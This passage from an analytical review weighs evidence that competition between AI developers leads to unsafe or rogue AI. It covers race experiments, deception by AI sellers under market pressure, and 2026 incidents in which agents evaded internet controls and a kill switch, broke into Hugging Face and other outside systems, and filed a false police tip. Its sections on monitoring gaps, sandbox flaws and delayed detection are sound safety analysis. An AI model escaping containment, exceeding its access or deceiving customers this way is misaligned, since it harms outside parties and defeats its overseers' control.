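In analyses that were not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest versions, this raised the odds by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 for a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means a rise to about 65 percent. If this effect were causal, one Unsafe choice would add about 0.15 Unsafe choices in reply, a feedback gain far too low for a runaway loop. The effect might be quite different among real companies.

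The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

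Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge two further limits of the experiment. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models and compared their choices in the first five rounds with those of the human players. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Most models tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people varied much more. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with 52 percent of its games fitting no common pattern.

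Races with three to five AI players did not become steadily more unsafe as players were added, so they don't confirm the simple prediction that more competitors mean more danger. How a player's position in the race affected its choices depended on its instructions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When Pham and colleagues told it to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

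These choices may reveal little about strategy, because a model can give a sensible-looking answer without following the race. Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model and found that it recalled the rules of the game correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

### AI systems that compete for customers

Competition might also directly make AI systems less honest, if companies train them to win customers. This would link an AI race to rogue AI even if no company cut its safety budget. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the idea with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In one variant, they also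 trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each version.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The percentage increases look dramatic partly because the starting rates were low. Some of the results, with the variant that used the audience's thoughts, were:

| Behavior | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
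|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The relation between success and dishonesty is less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain increased deception by only 5.7 percent. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Human judges preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56 percent of the time, so the improvement in persuasion was real in at least one case.

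It is also unclear whether competition caused the change, because the training rewards whatever an audience prefers, and a company with no rivals might train its model the same way. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of competition, because it varies how many products competing AI sellers have in common. Sellers rarely made up product features when their products were distinct, but did so much more often when they sold the same ones. This is better evidence that rivalry itself can reduce honesty, at least among AI sellers told to compete.

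Undesirable behavior can also spread without training or instructions to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), AI agents answer arithmetic problems in a market that rewards either accuracy or short answers. Successful agents pass on their written instructions to the next generation. The agents aren't told what the market rewards or that they can go bankrupt, yet they develop undesirable traits that the market doesn't directly reward. The experiment supports Hendrycks's argument that competition could act on AI systems like natural selection, though only in a very simple setting.

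Competition can also favor better behavior. In a tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for karma, the points Reddit users earn for popular posts. The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two that made the most came last. Nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. But penalties did not lead the moderately well-behaved models to improve, so an incentive to behave well may not change how some agents act.

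These results may differ because of who notices the harm. A customer who can't check a claim may reward a false one, while a forum that removes harmful posts penalizes them. All these experiments resemble a market for AI services more than a race between developers, who must decide how long to test a model or how much to spend on guarding it.

### Safety scores that follow capability

The chain from mistaken safety work to a rogue AI begins when a team confuses a gain in capability with a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) tests whether common measurements make this mistake easy. It compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard safety tests) with their general capability. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlate strongly with both capability and the computing power used in training. If the correlation with capability were 0.9, differences in capability would account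 for 81 percent of the variation in safety scores.

A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had mainly built a more capable model. The benchmark still has some value. A model that makes fewer medical errors because it knows more medicine is safer in that respect. But the score gives little evidence of whether safety work has improved the model more than greater capability alone would have.

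The correlation supports only the beginning of the chain. It doesn't show that safety teams are fooled, that competition makes them easier to fool, or that their mistake speeds up development. Testing those steps would require evidence about how teams choose their projects and what they do with the results.

### Role-play games

Role-play can include more of the connections at once, because players can make agreements, break them or respond to a crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a game in which participants play at least four governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, in a simulated race to advanced AI. The researchers asked the people who ran the games what decision-makers should know about the next ten years and how running the games had changed their own views.

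The games are useful for finding possibilities that a simple model leaves out, but not for estimating how likely they are. The organizers build the race into the game, so it can't show whether a race would arise on its own. Players may also take risks that they would avoid if real lives or their own companies were at stake. The facilitators' views are expert opinion based on what they saw, not measurements of how often one event led to another.

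### Links without a test

The link from competition to carelessness or dishonesty is the best tested, but the clearest comparison between more and less competition involves AI sellers, not developers. The race models support the link under some conditions and reverse it under others. The evidence on the confusion of capability with safety covers the benchmarks but not the people who use them.

None of these studies tests any step of the scenario in which a race leads to a leak and then to malicious use. They also don't test whether malicious use intensifies a race, or whether an arms race makes a loss of control deadlier. A useful and fairly simple next experiment would give some players a rival and let others develop the same technology alone, with the same rewards for speed and the same risk of disaster.

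## Incidents and company decisions that test the links

Accidents and company decisions can reveal details that a model leaves out, such as a warning that never reaches the right manager. They are weaker evidence of how often such things happen, because people mostly investigate cases that went wrong.

### Industrial accidents and competition

Hendrycks and colleagues blame three industrial disasters partly on competition. In the 1960s Ford was losing customers to imported cars, so it planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. It sold the car with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to market to compete with Airbus, without enough testing or pilot training for a new flight-control system. Two crashes killed 346 people. A Union Carbide subsidiary cut maintenance and staff training at its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, as profits fell.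 A gas leak there killed thousands of people in 1984.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" presents three disasters as organizational failures that happened without much competition. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, when the space race had largely ended. That April, a poorly prepared night crew mishandled a safety test at the state-run Chernobyl nuclear plant. In 1979, staff at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk neglected the biosecurity equipment, and the laboratory accidentally released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people.

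Challenger doesn't fit this division well. A few pages later, Hendrycks and colleagues themselves blame a culture in which "maintaining the pace of launches" came before safety. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also described the pressure to launch more often. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Europe's Ariane rocket also competed with the shuttle for commercial satellite launches.

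A budget, a political promise or a manager's target can rush an organization much as a rival can. If AI developers stopped racing each other, they would still have investors to satisfy and launch dates to meet, so some of the pressure to compromise safety would remain.

Sverdlovsk doesn't fit perfectly either, because military rivalry probably explains why the laboratory had anthrax, even if it doesn't explain the poor maintenance. The cases that suggest competition contributed to accidents are also mixed. Airbus faced the same rivalry as Boeing, but its competing aircraft, the A320neo, had no similar pair of crashes. The Bhopal plant's falling profits could have come from weak demand as well as from competitors.

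Accidents can also make an industry safer by leading to stricter rules, which is a dampening link. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. The saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood" describes this link. Hendrycks and colleagues quote it and argue that AI regulators should act before a catastrophe instead.

### Competitors and safety commitments

AI companies have sometimes named competition as a reason for changing their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

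In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

These two changes are good evidence that competition affects what companies promise, because the companies themselves cited it as a reason. The changes don't show that either company then skipped a safeguard it would otherwise have used. Companies may also prefer citing their rivals to admitting that a promise was expensive or hard to keep.

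In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, when earlier tests had lasted months, and linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said testing took less time because it had become more efficient and partly automated. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the number of days alone whether the testers missed anything.

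### The dispute over three fired researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

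The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by its agents, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

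Neither side mentions a rival or a deadline, so the dispute is weak evidence about AI races. OpenAI has not published the details that would let outsiders judge who is right. If Balesni is right, commercial interests overrode safety work. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing the kind of confidentiality that also helps prevent leaks.

The researchers also fear that communications about the dismissals have discouraged employees from openly disagreeing about safety. This could happen whatever the reason for the firings, if employees are unsure what they are allowed to say. Their silence would make problems harder to find, because outside evaluators depend partly on what employees tell them.

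### Leaks and misuse

The 2023 leak of Meta's language model LLaMA closely resembles the start of the leak scenario in the 2023 overview. Meta offered the model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted it online for anyone to download. No known catastrophe followed, but LLaMA was far less capable than today's models. Anyone can also run a leaked model privately, so smaller harms might never be discovered. Meta's decision to share the model widely with researchers led to the leak, and there is little sign that an AI race caused it.

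Malicious people often don't need a leaked model to misuse AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers used Anthropic's own service, so better protection against model theft would not have stopped them. This supports the earlier point that a leak adds less to the total risk when other routes to misuse exist.

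### Agents that broke into outside systems

The link from organizational failure to rogue behavior has much better evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past controls that should have kept them off the internet, then searched outside systems for help with the test.

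The agents obtained some private data and login credentials. Most of them already had the correct answers by then but wrongly believed that the grading system would not accept them, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some agents refused to take part.

OpenAI's decisions made the incident more likely. It ran the test without many of the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also did not run its automated systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realize how serious this was, and testing resumed after repairs.

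The test also encouraged risky behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that keeps trying to solve an impossible task has more reason to look for a way around it.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. The models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell, and the largest reduction was a factor of 100 or more. This is unusually direct evidence that an organization's choices affect rogue behavior, because it compares results from the same test with and without some of the safeguards.

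OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is less convincing, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they should do well on that case.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The same outside partner built all four tests. OpenAI has described a similar mistake by Irregular, a company that tests its models.

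These cases are harder to classify as rogue AI. A model that treats a real server as simulated and attacks it may be doing what its testers asked. The organizational failure is clear, since somebody connected the test to the internet by mistake. Whether the model should have detected that the server was real and stopped is a separate question.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions on data and in some cases exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

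### Delays in noticing and reporting

Companies often discovered these incidents late or were slow to tell the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of it until September. Fortune reported in October that a Claude model had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

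| Incident | When it began | Later step | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs before the Hugging Face break-in | Late May 2026 | Security alert on July 19 | 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11, 2026 | Security alert on July 19 | 8 days |
| Medicare portal breach | June 2026 | Government informed in September | 3 months |
| Unauthorized access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | 7 months |
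| False police tip by Claude | July 2026 | Detected and reported | 2 months |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. During a delay like this, an agent can keep acting, and a victim can't easily protect itself against an attack it doesn't understand.

Anthropic's January case shows that the number of incidents a company reports depends on how widely it searches. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and missed the case because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or worse severity. If it had stopped after the first search, it would have reported three incidents in good faith when there were four.

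### Pauses and tighter controls

The same incidents also led companies to slow down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small example from before the Hugging Face break-in became public. OpenAI was trying out a model for long tasks internally when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

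For two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. The delays and extra computing suggest that the slowdown was real, though much of the company's other work continued.

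The new safeguards did not prevent another failure on September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced them. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

During this pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

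Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes what OpenAI did during the pause in training. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the training environment, and OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The exercise, which followed a safety failure, also made other people's software safer by uncovering a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool whose developers have since released updated versions. When training resumed, the models had no internet access.

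Two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedures OpenAI announced in August, which gave staff 30 minutes after an alert to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or a monitoring system takes to decide on a halt, and a fast shutdown can't help until that decision is made.

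Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to its own incidents by cutting off live internet access for internal evaluations. This protects outside websites but may make the tests less realistic, because a model could behave well on an imitation website and still cause trouble on a real one.

### Restricted releases

Fear of malicious use can slow a release before any harm occurs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. These organizations could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

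The restriction therefore gave defenders about two months. It is unclear how much misuse this prevented. In June the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was much better than expected at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra, which *Path to Astra* rates as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for release. In both cases the danger of misuse led the developer to take extra precautions, but neither company kept such models from the public for long.

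### Whether rivals also slowed down

A pause by one company reduces the pressure of a race much more if its rivals pause too. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented behavior that might require such a pause. Anthropic had already disclosed three of the break-ins by Claude, though these happened in tests that lacked the safeguards of its released models.

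Axios also reported that both companies had slowed some releases or were giving models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping. The leading developers had signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of a slowdown than pausing a training run.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked with staff about a coordinated voluntary pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that rivals might be hard to persuade. OpenAI paused training for 11 days later that month, and no rival is known to have joined it. The pause was so short that it is a poor test of whether others would have followed or tried to take advantage.

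OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for leading developers to act together and for governments to change incentives and make monitoring easier, rather than relying on voluntary restraint alone. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies find it easier to keep to a safe pace when they can see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI would also benefit commercially if its competitors had to slow down when it did.

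### No complete chain

No recorded AI case involves a race leading to an organizational failure and then to catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face break-in comes closest, because it involved organizational failures, behavior that nobody intended and harm to another company. But OpenAI doesn't blame competition for the missing safeguards in its account, and the harm was limited.

Each of the other cases shows only part of the chain. Competition influenced safety commitments, but nobody has traced a serious incident to the changes in those commitments. LLaMA leaked, but the leak caused no known catastrophe. Combining these cases into one story would hide that the later steps may be much less likely than the first. The 737 MAX is a fuller example of competition leading to deaths, but it involved a conventional technology with a known kind of failure.

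Case evidence also lacks a comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of large manufacturers face strong competition and that competition has no effect on accidents. If someone picks three accidents at random, there is still a 51 percent chance that all three happened at such companies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To learn whether competition affects accidents, researchers would also need to study companies that had none.

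Disclosure makes comparisons between AI companies harder still, because a developer that searches thoroughly for misbehavior and reports what it finds may look more dangerous than one that doesn't search at all. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, while Reuters reported that the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. One case can affect many organizations, so the figures don't prove that OpenAI hid anything, but the published cases are clearly not a random sample.

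Competition is also easy to blame after an accident, both for a company that wants an excuse and for a critic, who can use it to explain almost any mistake. Documents from before an accident are better evidence of its influence. In an internal email from Microsoft's 2023 push into AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues quote, the executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The email shows that competition was shaping attitudes before anyone needed an excuse, but it doesn't show that Microsoft skipped any particular safety test as a result.
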